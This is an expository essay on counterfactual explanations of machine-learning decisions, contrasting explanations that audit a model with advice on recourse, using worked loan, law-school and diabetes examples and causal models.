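# Counterfactual explanations of machine learning decisions: auditing a model versus advising the person affected

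## A refused loan and the two questions it raises

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for an automated decision to go the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using these explanations to help people understand machine learning models that affect them. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The applicant can take this as a report on how the bank's model treated the application, or as advice to earn £15,000 more. The same explanation may not do both jobs well, for reasons that depend on how such a model works and what people want when they ask about it.

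### How a model comes to refuse someone

A lender that wants to use machine learning starts with its past customers. For each one, it has a set of recorded facts, called *features* (income, credit limit, debts that went to collectors), and knows how the loan turned out. A training procedure then looks for a rule that predicts the outcome from the features with as few mistakes as possible on those past cases. The resulting rule is a *classifier*, which takes a new applicant's features and returns yes or no. It usually does this in two steps, which *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes. The classifier first computes a *score*, ideally the probability of the good outcome given the features, and then answers yes if the score reaches a *threshold*. The threshold is chosen separately, so a lender that becomes more cautious can raise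 it, and some applicants will then lose their approval even though their features and scores have not changed.

Banks do use such models, mostly conservative ones. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's large banks. Ten of the thirteen banks that took part in its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) used AI for credit scoring. They reported using well-established machine learning techniques, and none used generative AI for this purpose. For most loans, staff make the decision using the model's output, though small retail loans sometimes go through automatically. None of the banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so its rule stays fixed until the bank trains a replacement. A claim in an explanation about what that rule would have returned for a different income is therefore either true or false.

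A classifier's *prediction* is its output about a person, and the *target* is the fact in the world that the output is about. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) built a small credit model whose target was whether a customer would miss a payment in the next twelve months. The model's prediction could be wrong, and the note describes three hypothetical applicants whom the lender wrongly turned down. One had an income of £180,000 and was using 11 percent of the available credit. The model, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, based its prediction of a missed payment only on debts that had gone to collectors in the past two years. Another applicant had no such debts, but the lender's data included a collection account by mistake. Errors like these are hard to see in real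 lending, because a lender that refuses someone never finds out whether that person would have paid.

What people do can also affect the prediction and the target differently. König and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to keep infected visitors out and, for those without a recent Covid test, predicts infection partly from symptoms. An infected visitor who takes cough drops on the way in may change the prediction but will still be infected.

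### A lender with a simple rule

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender whose rule one can work through by hand. It looks at two features, annual salary and bank balance. The score is the salary plus five times the balance, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank scores

75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000,

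which is $25,000 short, so the lender refuses. The score here is a sum of money and has no reading as a probability. A dollar in the bank moves it five times as far as a dollar of salary. The natural target, which the example leaves unsaid, is whether the applicant would repay, and nothing in the arithmetic settles that.

In the example, home-seekers also save 30 percent of their salary, a fact about the world outside the classifier. Salary is therefore a cause of bank balance. If someone's pay goes up, their savings go up too, but a gift from an aunt raises the balance without changing the salary. A list of customers might show that people with high salaries tend to have high balances, but it could show a similar pattern if family savings had paid for the education that led to the salary. To predict how changing one would affect the other, we need to know which causes which.

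None of this is in the classifier, which adds up whatever two numbers arrive. Someone can type a higher salary into the form, leave the balance box as it was, and get a perfectly good score out. A person who really gets a raise will usually find the balance moving as well. (Writing such dependencies down exactly takes a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable comes about.)

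### "Why did you refuse me?" and "What should I do now?"

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) opens with the example of a 28-year-old software engineer whose bank has denied her a mortgage. She wants to know why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in future.

The "why" is incomplete. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and one of his main findings is that such questions are *contrastive*: people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, usually one they had expected. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. The foil mostly goes unspoken, but it determines what counts as an answer. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth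 opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for that too.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that not every why-question has a foil. In their view, people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, to see how it fits into the world, and they ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. Someone who hoped for a loan and did not get it is fairly clearly in the second situation.

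For the applicant who scored $200,000, the obvious foil is approval, and the answer is that the score fell $25,000 short. A different foil can lead to a different answer. If a colleague on the same salary, with $40,000 in the bank, got the loan, the answer to "Why was I refused and not her?" is the difference in their bank balances. If the applicant got a loan last year on the same figures, when the threshold was still $200,000, the answer to "Why was I refused now and not then?" is that the lender raised the threshold, not anything about the applicant.

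Even the obvious foil for a refusal, acceptance, is a little awkward. In Miller's account, the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a specific alternative makes explaining easier. To explain why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes. With a bare negation, answering "why this rather than not this?" amounts to listing all the causes. When a classifier has only two outputs, "refused rather than accepted" looks a lot like a bare negation. A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by picking one profile that the model would accept and pointing to the differences. That keeps the answer short, but a different profile would have produced different reasons.

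"What should I do now?" is about the applicant's life as much as the model. Karimi and colleagues restate the engineer's two questions as what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led her to develop that profile. One can name a profile knowing only how the classifier's output depends on its inputs. To recommend actions, one also has to know how the inputs affect each other, such as how salary affects savings, and records of past customers alone are not enough to determine this.

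Contesting a decision and seeking *recourse* also differ in timing. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say that people contest to change a past decision and seek recourse to change a future one. They grant that the information needed for each can overlap. Someone planning a new application still wants to know which features counted against the old one and whether the lender will keep deciding the same way.

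### Who else asks

People other than the applicant also want a model's decisions explained. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) notes that those who build a system want to know whether it works as intended, whether its decisions seem sensible and whether it complies with equality law. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives several reasons for explaining models, including that financial supervisors need to check that a bank follows the rules on using models and that bias against a group of customers is not going unnoticed. Lenders also need explanations because a model that nobody in the bank understands is a risk to the bank. The paper cites guidance for insurance supervisors, according to which auditors and supervisors need more technical detail than policyholders do.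 But lenders also have reasons to disclose little, and Wachter and colleagues mention trade secrets and the worry that people will manipulate the system once they know how it works.

Many of these questions are about the model as a whole. Huang and Grote treat this as a separate purpose, which they call justification: deciding whether it is defensible to use the model at all, on everyone it will assess. For this purpose, the developers and the institution carry the burden of proof. But an applicant who contests a refusal has to find the error themselves, which can be hard. Belton and colleagues showed 8,860 UK adults decisions about the hypothetical applicants, with some kind of explanation, and asked them to judge the decisions. More than 90 percent challenged the refusal caused by the false collection account. When the model had overlooked an income of £280,000, only about half challenged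 the refusal, even in the group that did best.

An *audit explanation* shows how a model decides, which people need both to check the model and to contest one of its decisions. A *recourse recommendation* advises a person on how to obtain a favourable decision later. Researchers can measure success at such purposes separately. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) score an explanation for a developer by how well the model performs after the developer uses the explanation to improve it. For a refused applicant, they multiply whether the person follows the recommendation by how much the person benefits from doing so, then average the product over people. Advice therefore scores zero if nobody follows it or if following it brings no benefit. The developer's measure includes neither quantity, so an explanation that scores well on it may not help the applicant.

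One explanation cannot always answer both of the applicant's questions, because a reason can be true and still fail as advice. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it if need be, and change the next one, though they allowed that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to name. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) describes a family whose application for US public housing fails on two separate counts, because its assets exceed the limit and because it owns a home it could live in. A language model correctly explained the refusal by the assets. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused because of the home.

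## The closest input that the model would decide differently

The bank's statement about £30,000 and £45,000 is an example of what Wachter and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation gives the score that the model returned and the values of the variables that led to it. It then gives other values for those variables, and the score that the model would have returned for them if "all other variables had remained constant". Many such statements are true of any one refusal, since an income of £60,000 would presumably have secured the loan too. Wachter and colleagues therefore add that an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. A *Wachter-style counterfactual* is the alternative input that an ideal explanation describes, which is the closest input to the person's own that the model would decide differently.

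### Close worlds and sensitive beliefs

The word "closest" comes from philosophy. On David Lewis's 1973 account, which Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) summarise in *From What Ifs to Insights*, "If A were the case, then B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world where A holds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and closeness is similarity to how things are. According to Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Lewis held that close worlds keep the laws of nature and that differences in particular facts count for little, but he admitted that similarity remained the weak spot of his theory. For a classifier, the worlds are just lists of feature values, so *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) interprets similarity as a distance between two such lists, though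 someone still has to choose which distance to use.

Wachter and colleagues also draw on the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if their belief is *sensitive*, meaning that they would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues borrow the form of this condition to say that another fact q explains someone's belief that p if they would not believe p had q been false. Their example is a person who thinks someone trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, though it presumably has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a low income can explain a lending model's prediction "will not repay" whether or not income affects repayment. A counterfactual explanation is about the prediction, so one can check it without knowing anything about the target.

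*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2013) had already used a similar idea in machine learning. It explained why a classifier had labelled a web page as, say, adult content by finding a set of words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues call this the most closely related earlier work, but point out that the method only deletes words. It does not extend easily to a feature like salary, which can go up or down by any amount.

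### How the search works

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, or *weights*. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate x′, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows quickly as they move apart. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the candidate and x, which is smallest when nothing changes. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily missing the wanted output counts relative to distance.

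Maximising over λ looks odd, but it has a simple effect. If a candidate misses the target, one can make its total as large as one likes by raising λ, so only candidates that hit the target can win. The formula is therefore another way of writing "minimise the distance, subject to f(x′) = y′", which is how Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, state the problem. In practice, Wachter and colleagues start with some λ, solve for x′, raise λ and solve again, until the output is close enough to the target. (Other papers attach λ to the distance instead, in which case lowering it brings the output closer.)

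The applicant with a salary of $75,000, $25,000 in the bank and a score of $200,000 shows what raising λ does. Suppose the target is the threshold of $225,000, amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the distance is the change in salary plus the change in balance. Since a dollar in the bank raises the score more than a dollar of salary, the search changes only the balance.

| λ | Best change in balance | Resulting score |
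|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | $200,000 |
| 0.01 | +$3,000 | $215,000 |
| 0.1 | +$4,800 | $224,000 |
| 1 | +$4,980 | $224,900 |

With a very small λ, the best candidate is the unchanged application, because any change adds more to the distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target. As λ grows, the change approaches $5,000 but never reaches it. This lender would still refuse someone with a score of $224,900, so whoever runs the search should set the target slightly past the threshold.

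For a neural network, the search can get stuck at a candidate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result, which may still not be the closest input. The search also uses the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to a small change in each input variable. The "black box" of their title thus stays closed to the applicant, but the lender's own software needs access to at least the gradients.

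Many other methods explain a prediction by fitting a simple model, often a straight line, to the complicated one near the person's input. Wachter and colleagues use a curve of a single variable to show how this can go wrong. In their example, a person wants to lower their score to −10. A straight line fitted at their current position suggests changing the variable to −2.5, but the true score there is 91.5. The counterfactual search finds 2.15, which works. The search can hardly fail in the same way, because it runs the real model on the candidate value.

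### The distance decides the answer

If the applicant changes only one feature, she needs either $25,000 more salary (a 33 percent rise) or $5,000 more in the bank (a 20 percent rise). Karimi and colleagues give both as possible nearest counterfactuals. Which one is nearest depends on the distance measure.

In plain dollars, raising the balance alone is a much smaller change than raising the salary alone. But under ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the closest input combines $962 more salary with $4,808 more in the bank. It lies about $4,903 away, slightly less than the $5,000 for the balance alone. Euclidean distance squares each change, so a small change in any feature adds very little, and the closest input tends to change everything a bit. The L1 or Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes instead, so the hundredth dollar of change adds as much distance as the first.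 The shortest route is then to put the whole change into the most effective feature. The resulting answers are *sparse*, meaning that they change few features, which makes them easier to explain to people.

Features also come in different units, such as dollars and years, and even a dollar of salary is not obviously comparable to a dollar of savings. In the version that the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* published in 2018, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by its *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of people in the data from the feature's median. The total distance is the sum of |change| / MAD over the features, so the same change adds less to the distance if the feature varies more between people. The MAD is also less sensitive to a few extreme values than the more common standard deviation. Wachter and colleagues offer this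 distance only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

Scaling can reverse the answer to the loan question. If the MAD is $20,000 for salary and $10,000 for balance, the salary change has length 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25 and the balance change has length 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5, so the explanation mentions the balance. If customers' salaries vary more and their balances vary less, with MADs of $30,000 and $4,000, the lengths are 0.83 and 1.25, and the explanation mentions the salary. In general, it mentions the salary whenever the salary's MAD is more than five times the balance's. Two lenders with the same rule and different customers could therefore give the same applicant different explanations, both correct about the lender's model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) raise this problem in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They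 note that most of the literature followed Wachter and colleagues in using the L1 distance with the MAD, but that it is unclear what the scaled differences mean without some outside point of reference.

### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues show the same effect on real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. Even this network had 941 weights, far too many to describe to a student. They chose the data partly because models trained on them are known to be biased against Black students. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0, the average.

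With an unscaled squared distance, the answers made little sense. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search treated it like any other number and returned races of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues removed these values by running the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the closer result. The grades were still absurd. The unscaled distance treats one GPA point as equal to one exam point, although GPAs span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. The shortest way to change the prediction was therefore to move the GPA, even to impossible values. The table shows results for three of the students, with race restricted to 0 or 1 throughout.

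| Student and predicted score | Actual GPA, LSAT | Squared distance, unscaled | Squared distance, scaled by standard deviation | L1 distance, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| Black, −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| White, −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The model predicted above-average grades for the first student, so reaching the average means doing worse. Rescaling brings the GPAs back to normal values, and using the L1 distance leaves them unchanged. Every column uses the same model, so the apparent reason for the prediction shifts from mostly GPA to mostly the exam only because the distance changed.

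With race restricted to 0 or 1, the answers for both Black students in the experiment include changing race to white. This is evidence that race affects the model's output, because if race had no effect, dropping that change would give a closer input with the same output. Freiesleben makes the same point about gender. An alternative that is close but not the closest might include a switch from female to male that the model ignores, and the applicant would take it for a cause. But an answer that leaves race out is no evidence that race did not matter. None of the white students' answers changes race, and they come from the same network. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and say that large-scale statistics are likely to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions. Barocas and colleagues worry that focusing on the features that are easiest to change might hide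 the fact that a decision depended largely on race.

In their other example, which has more features, Wachter and colleagues used a database about women of Pima heritage to train a similar network. It predicted the risk of diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 1, from eight variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They asked what would give each woman a score of 0.5, using the L1 distance with the MAD and keeping each variable within its range in the training data. Two of the three women they report would have scored 0.51 with a different insulin level (154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other), and the third with different insulin and glucose levels. Wachter and colleagues compare these answers to the risk factors that doctors already quote to patients. But a woman could not tell from them how to get her insulin to 154.3, or whether doing so would make diabetes less likely.

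### The same mathematics as an attack

An *adversarial example* is an input made to fool a model, usually by altering a real one slightly. In one well-known case, an image classifier mistook a turtle for a rifle. An attacker can produce such an input by looking for the smallest change that alters the model's output, which is also how one looks for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest change found by DeepFool, a method for attacking image classifiers, as "a counterfactual by a different name".

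Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the two are. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the smallest Euclidean change that reaches the threshold is

(gap in score / sum of squared weights) × weights.

For the loan applicant, that is 25,000 / 26 × (1, 5), or $962 of salary and $4,808 of balance, and DeepFool would return the same numbers. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on real data about income and bail. For neural networks, Wachter's method and two attack methods produced nearly the same ranking of features by how much to change them, with average rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. But the researchers used Euclidean distance for all the methods and let every feature change. Wachter and colleagues had recommended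 an L1 distance, partly because attacks tend to make small changes to many variables. The experiment shows that the searches give similar results when they use the same distance, but it is weaker evidence about explanations built with the L1 distance.

People disagree about whether counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the inputs mean anything to people. On their view, "your income was too low" is an explanation, whereas a list of altered pixels is not. Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may or may not be. His thought experiment involves a classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong. Given a picture of a 3, one can still search for the closest picture that the classifier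 would call a 9, and that picture explains something about the classifier. But it really is a 9, so it is not an adversarial example. In Freiesleben's version of the loan case, an applicant who learns that she needs a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan has a counterfactual explanation. If she gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, because the model counts pets and the bank never checks, she has used an adversarial example.

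Freiesleben's argument seems right as a point about definitions, but it offers little reassurance to someone who runs the search. The formula doesn't refer to the target, so the search finds an input that the model would decide differently without checking whether that decision would be correct.

### Keeping to inputs that could occur

Whether the search finds a sensible alternative or a mistake depends a good deal on the data. Images have so many pixels that the training examples cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Freiesleben argues that a search for a nearby image with a different label will probably find something unlike anything in the training data, where the model's output is unreliable. This is less of a problem for tables with a few meaningful columns, but it still occurs, as the GPA of 8.4 shows. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for the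 answer to come from a "possible world" as to be close.

Later researchers required the input to be *plausible*, meaning that it could realistically occur. Limiting each feature to its normal range helps, but it doesn't rule out unrealistic combinations, such as an age of 22 with a work history of 20 years. Karimi and colleagues restate the search as finding the closest input in a plausible set that the model decides differently. The set might be a region where the training data are fairly dense. Verma and colleagues describe how researchers gradually extended the original formula to consider only features that people can change, penalise changing many features, and penalise straying from the training data. Verma and colleagues picture an applicant with two ways across the boundary. The shorter way leads to a profile unlike anyone's in the data, and the longer one stays among profiles that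 real people have. The penalty for straying from the data makes the search pick the longer one.

This is probably an improvement for someone who wants to know what a successful application looks like, but it may not be for an engineer looking for faults, who might want to find strange inputs that the model wrongly accepts.

There are now many ways to run the search. Verma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers that proposed algorithms, and Karimi and colleagues sort the early ones by technique. Some follow the gradient, as Wachter and colleagues did. Others use integer programming, which handles a mix of numbers and yes-or-no features, or satisfiability solvers, which can guarantee how close the answer is to the true minimum. Some look for a path through real data points, try inputs in growing spheres around the original, or use genetic algorithms. C-CHVAE, one of the methods that Pawelczyk and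 colleagues tested, first trains a second model to generate realistic inputs and searches only among those. Other methods learn to predict the counterfactual directly, which avoids a new search for each person. The definition has changed less than the techniques, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) still describes counterfactual explanations as minimal changes to the input that would alter the prediction. Google adopted the idea early, building counterfactual explanations into its What-If Tool in September 2018, according to the University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a case study of the influence of Wachter's research.

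### Three aims and no causal model

Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation can help a person understand a decision, contest it and change the next one.

The explanation helps people understand a decision by picking out the facts it depended on, so nobody has to follow 941 weights. It also helps them contest the decision by narrowing down what to check. A company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about someone, who would otherwise have to check all of them for errors. An applicant who learns that the loan depended on income can check whether the bank has the right income. The explanation also gives the applicant some idea of whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again, provided the lender keeps its model or something close to it. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to accept anyone who meets the stated terms within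 a certain time.

The formula treats salary and balance as independent numbers, using no knowledge of how the features affect each other. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this is naive. They defend it, among other reasons, because the explanation can guide people in auditing their own data, where errors are often independent. If a clerk typed $25,000 for a balance that was really $30,000, correcting the entry doesn't change the salary. They add that the L1 distance corresponds to a standard statistical model of such errors, the Laplace distribution. They also argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. A hospital would find it very difficult to work out how age, pregnancies and body mass index influence one another and then convey this to patients, and the result might be irrelevant to what the patients want to know. Wachter and colleagues allow that experts could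 use such a model, for instance to choose a treatment, but they wanted to see how far one can get with minimal assumptions.

The argument about data errors is good for people who want to understand or contest a decision. The model receives only the entries in an application, so to see what it did with them, one should change one entry and leave the rest alone. But the argument does not carry over to advice. Wachter and colleagues concede that deliberately changing one thing may change others, as when a new career brings a new income, and that this may make a counterfactual a poor guide to future behaviour. The loan applicant's savings would probably grow with her salary, so she may not need the full $25,000 raise.

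## Counting the effects of an action

Advice for the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank depends on what her next application would look like if she got a raise. Karimi and colleagues, who devised the example, worked this out from equations for what determines salary and savings. A raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than $25,000, because her savings grow with her salary.

### From a raise to a new application

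A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value in terms of its causes and of unobserved factors. For the loan example, the equations are

salary := U₁

balance := 0.3 × salary + U₂.

U₁ and U₂ stand for factors missing from the data. U₁ covers everything that determines the applicant's salary, and U₂ is the part of her balance that doesn't come from saving 30 percent of her salary, such as a gift from an aunt. Karimi and colleagues assume that the two are independent, so no hidden cause, such as rich parents, affects both salary and balance. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. Rearranging the equation to get the salary from the balance, as one could with an ordinary equation, would wrongly imply that a deposit leads to a pay rise. A *causal graph* shows only the arrows between variables, here one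 from salary to balance, not the size of the effect.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value by replacing that variable's equation in the model with the value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If the applicant's salary becomes $85,000, the second equation still holds, so her balance changes too. If she sets her balance to $30,000 instead, that value replaces the second equation and her salary stays the same.

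A *structural counterfactual* is the set of features a particular person would have after an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a procedure for computing it in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. For a $10,000 raise, the steps are as follows.

1. *Abduction* recovers the unobserved factors from the features the applicant has now. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, and she has $25,000, so her U₂ is $2,500.
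2. *Action* replaces the salary equation with salary := $85,000.
3. *Prediction* runs the equations again with her own U₂. Her new balance is 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Her score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, exactly the threshold. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the score directly and another $1.50 through savings, so a $10,000 raise closes the $25,000 gap.

Abduction makes the answer specific to her. In the data that Karimi and colleagues simulated for this example, U₂ averages zero, so a typical person earning $85,000 has $25,500 in the bank and a score of $212,500. An adviser who only looked up people with that salary would conclude that the raise was too small.

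The equations do not include time. The extra $3,000 takes a while to save, so if the applicant reapplies a week after her raise, her balance will still be $25,000 and her score only $210,000. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), a doctoral thesis partly about recourse, argues that recommendations should account for how long actions take to have their effects.

An action on a variable that has causes of its own can also be modelled in two ways, by replacing their influence or by adding to it. Setting the applicant's balance to a fixed value removes the influence of her salary on it, which seldom happens when someone receives a gift. Suppose her aunt gives her $2,000. If the calculation fixes her balance at $27,000, she also needs a raise of $15,000. If it adds the gift to her usual saving, a raise of $6,000 is enough. Karimi and colleagues call the second kind of intervention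 additive, and point out that it would be unwise to advise someone to give up saving. Some actions can only be additive, such as giving insulin to a patient whose body goes on regulating it. Whoever sets up the calculation has to choose the kind of intervention for each variable beforehand, based on what the variable means.

### The cheapest action that works

*Causal recourse* is the cheapest intervention that leads to acceptance once its effects on other features are counted. Karimi and colleagues state it as an optimisation:

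minimise cost(A) over the actions A that the person can carry out,

subject to h(x_A) = "accept".

Here h is the classifier, and x_A, which has to be plausible, is the structural counterfactual for action A. Wachter and colleagues minimised the distance between the old input and the new one. This problem counts only the change that the person makes directly, not its effects on other features. The best action may therefore lead to a profile further from the original than the Wachter-style counterfactual.

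In the loan example, the choice is between a $10,000 raise and a $5,000 deposit. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of that feature in the data, which makes the deposit count as about twice as large a change as the raise. If the changes were measured in dollars, the deposit would be the smaller one, and the causal method would recommend it. An adviser can use equations for salary and savings to work out what an action leads to, but somebody still has to decide how hard the action is.

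People can also treat a Wachter-style counterfactual as an instruction, changing the features that differ and letting the others respond. Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, this is guaranteed to produce the intended profile, and therefore acceptance, only if the changed features do not affect any other features. The savings balance affects no other feature, so a $5,000 deposit produces exactly the intended profile. A $25,000 raise, however, also increases savings by $7,500 and takes the score to $262,500. The applicant gets the loan, but with a raise $15,000 larger than she needed. To end up with the profile in the explanation, she would have to get rid of the extra savings.

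Sometimes the side effects work against the person. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1, in some unit of money. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 is 0.5 short. If nothing else changed, 0.5 more income would be enough. But suppose that spending rises by *a* for every extra unit of income. A raise of δ then widens the gap between income and spending by only (1 − *a*)δ, so the raise has to be

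δ = 0.5 / (1 − *a*).

If people spend half of any extra income (*a* is one half), the person needs a raise of 1, and if they spend four fifths of it, the person needs a raise of 2.5. If *a* is 1 or more, no raise is large enough. Someone who followed the non-causal advice when *a* is one half would get the recommended raise, apply again and be 0.25 short. The paper's inequality subtracts the extra spending from the old spending instead of adding it, but the solution is correct.

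Karimi and colleagues give a similar example from farming. A team wants a higher predicted rice yield, and the nearest counterfactual has the paddy at a higher altitude. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so moving the paddy uphill may not improve the prediction.

If the causal model is right and acting on a Wachter-style counterfactual would work, the solution to the optimisation never takes more effort than doing so. The optimisation searches all the actions open to the person, including those the counterfactual suggests, and picks the one that works with the least effort.

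Karimi and colleagues compared the effort required by causal and non-causal advice using the German credit data, a standard set of records about bank customers. Of the four features they considered, gender and age affect the amount of credit, which in turn affects the time to repay it. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months and whom the classifier rated as risky. The non-causal advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment time to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, the causal advice took 42 percent less effort.

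They repeated the comparison for 50 people with unfavourable predictions. Non-causal advice required 39 percent more effort on average when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. The standard deviations were 24 and 8 percentage points.

These figures depend on a causal model that Karimi and colleagues estimated by fitting straight lines to the data. Nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked. The measure of effort divides the $800 that the man would give up by the range of credit amounts in the data, so it may not reflect how much he needed the money. The experiment shows that counting side effects can greatly change the recommendation, but it is weaker evidence about how much effort real applicants would save.

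Wachter and colleagues left out causal models partly because they are hard to build. Karimi and colleagues agree that the true model is rarely available, but reply that anyone who recommends actions faces this problem. Advice taken straight from a Wachter-style counterfactual also relies on a causal assumption, either that the features do not affect each other or that the person can hold the others fixed without effort. This reply seems right for advice, because leaving out the arrow from salary to savings amounts to assuming that a raise adds nothing to savings, which is less realistic than a guess of 30 percent.

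### What the data leave open

The true equations are rarely available, and learning them from data requires further assumptions. Beretta, following Pearl, describes three levels of causal knowledge. Records of what happened show which variables go together. With a causal graph, one can predict the effects of interventions on a population. Determining what would have happened to one person also requires the equations. Each level requires stronger assumptions than the one before, and many of these assumptions cannot be tested.

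Plečko and colleagues give an example in which even a perfect experiment does not settle what a person should do. To give their symbols a meaning, suppose that X is 1 for people who have taken a course in managing money and 0 for everyone else. A classifier accepts anyone whose credit score W is at least 1. The score also depends on an unobserved factor U, which follows a bell curve centred on zero. There are two candidate models:

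- In model A, W = X + U for everyone.
- In model B, W = U without the course and W = 1 − U with it.

In model A, the course adds 1 to everybody's score. In model B, people who would have done well without the course do badly with it, and vice versa. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the scores of people who took the course have the same distribution in both models, centred on 1. Assigning people to the course at random would not distinguish the models either, since both predict the same results.

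Suppose someone hasn't taken the course and has a score of 0.5. Her U is 0.5 in both models. If she takes the course, her score will be 1.5 in model A, and the classifier will accept her. In model B, it will still be 0.5. To find out which model is right, one would have to observe the same person in the same circumstances both with and without the course.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, used an example of this kind to prove a general result. If the features that a person acts on affect any other features, then in general nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data they have. Even knowing the equations may not be enough, because in some models several values of the unobserved factors fit the same person, and abduction cannot determine which is right. Neither problem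 arises for the $5,000 deposit, as long as having more in the bank does not affect salary.

### Leaving a margin for error

Since an action usually can't be guaranteed to work, Karimi and colleagues look for actions that will probably work. They assume that the causal graph is known, perhaps from experts, and that no hidden causes affect several features at once. They propose two methods, which differ in their other assumptions.

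One method keeps the three steps but allows for many possible equations. It assumes that each variable is some function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and uses a Gaussian process to weigh the functions that could have produced the data. Each action then leads to a range of structural counterfactuals for the person. The method requires the average classifier score over this range to exceed the threshold of 0.5 by a chosen multiple of the score's standard deviation. A larger multiple makes the advice safer but usually harder to follow.

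The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of the action on similar people, rather than predicting what would happen to one person. Similar people share the features that the action cannot affect. For someone considering a raise, these might include age and gender but not savings.

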